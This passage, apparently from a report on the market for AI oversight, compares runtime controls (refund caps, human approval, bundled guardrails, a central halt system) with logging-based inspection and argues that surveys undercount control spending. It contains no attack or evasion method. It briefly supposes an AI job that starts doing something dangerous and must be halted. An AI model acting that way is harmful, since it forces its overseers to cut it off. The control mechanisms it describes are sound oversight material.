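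Both sides are partly right, because they are mostly talking about different checks. Detecting a request for help with a biological weapon depends on access to the model, so its developer is well placed to do it. Deciding whether a refund is too large depends on the shop's orders and policy, so the shop could set that rule itself and let any competent supplier run it. Independence matters most for testing whether the control works.

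### Controls that leave no trace in the market

Companies build much runtime control for themselves instead of buying it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would be too slow to stop a particular refund, but it suits OpenAI's need to stop a long-running job that has started to do something dangerous.

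The 33 in-house adopters in DSIT's survey are likely a small fraction of the companies that control their own AI. A programmer who wrote a refund cap into a shop's payment system would probably not think of it as AI assurance, particularly if the cap was written before the shop had an AI agent.

Human approval is even easier to overlook. If the shop's agent handles 200,000 refunds a month and an employee spends one minute approving each, the work takes about 3,300 hours and costs $100,000 at $30 an hour. That is 12 times what the most expensive of the five observability platforms would charge to log everything. A survey of software spending would include the logging but not the approvals, so the shop would appear to have invested only in inspection.

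Bundled guardrails cause a similar error. If a company gets its guardrails free with its model and pays $5,000 a month for tracing, all its visible spending is on inspection, even if the guardrails block thousands of requests. This may be why control appears more common in surveys of use than in price lists and sales figures. The market could also appear to shift towards control simply because a provider began charging for guardrails its customers already had.
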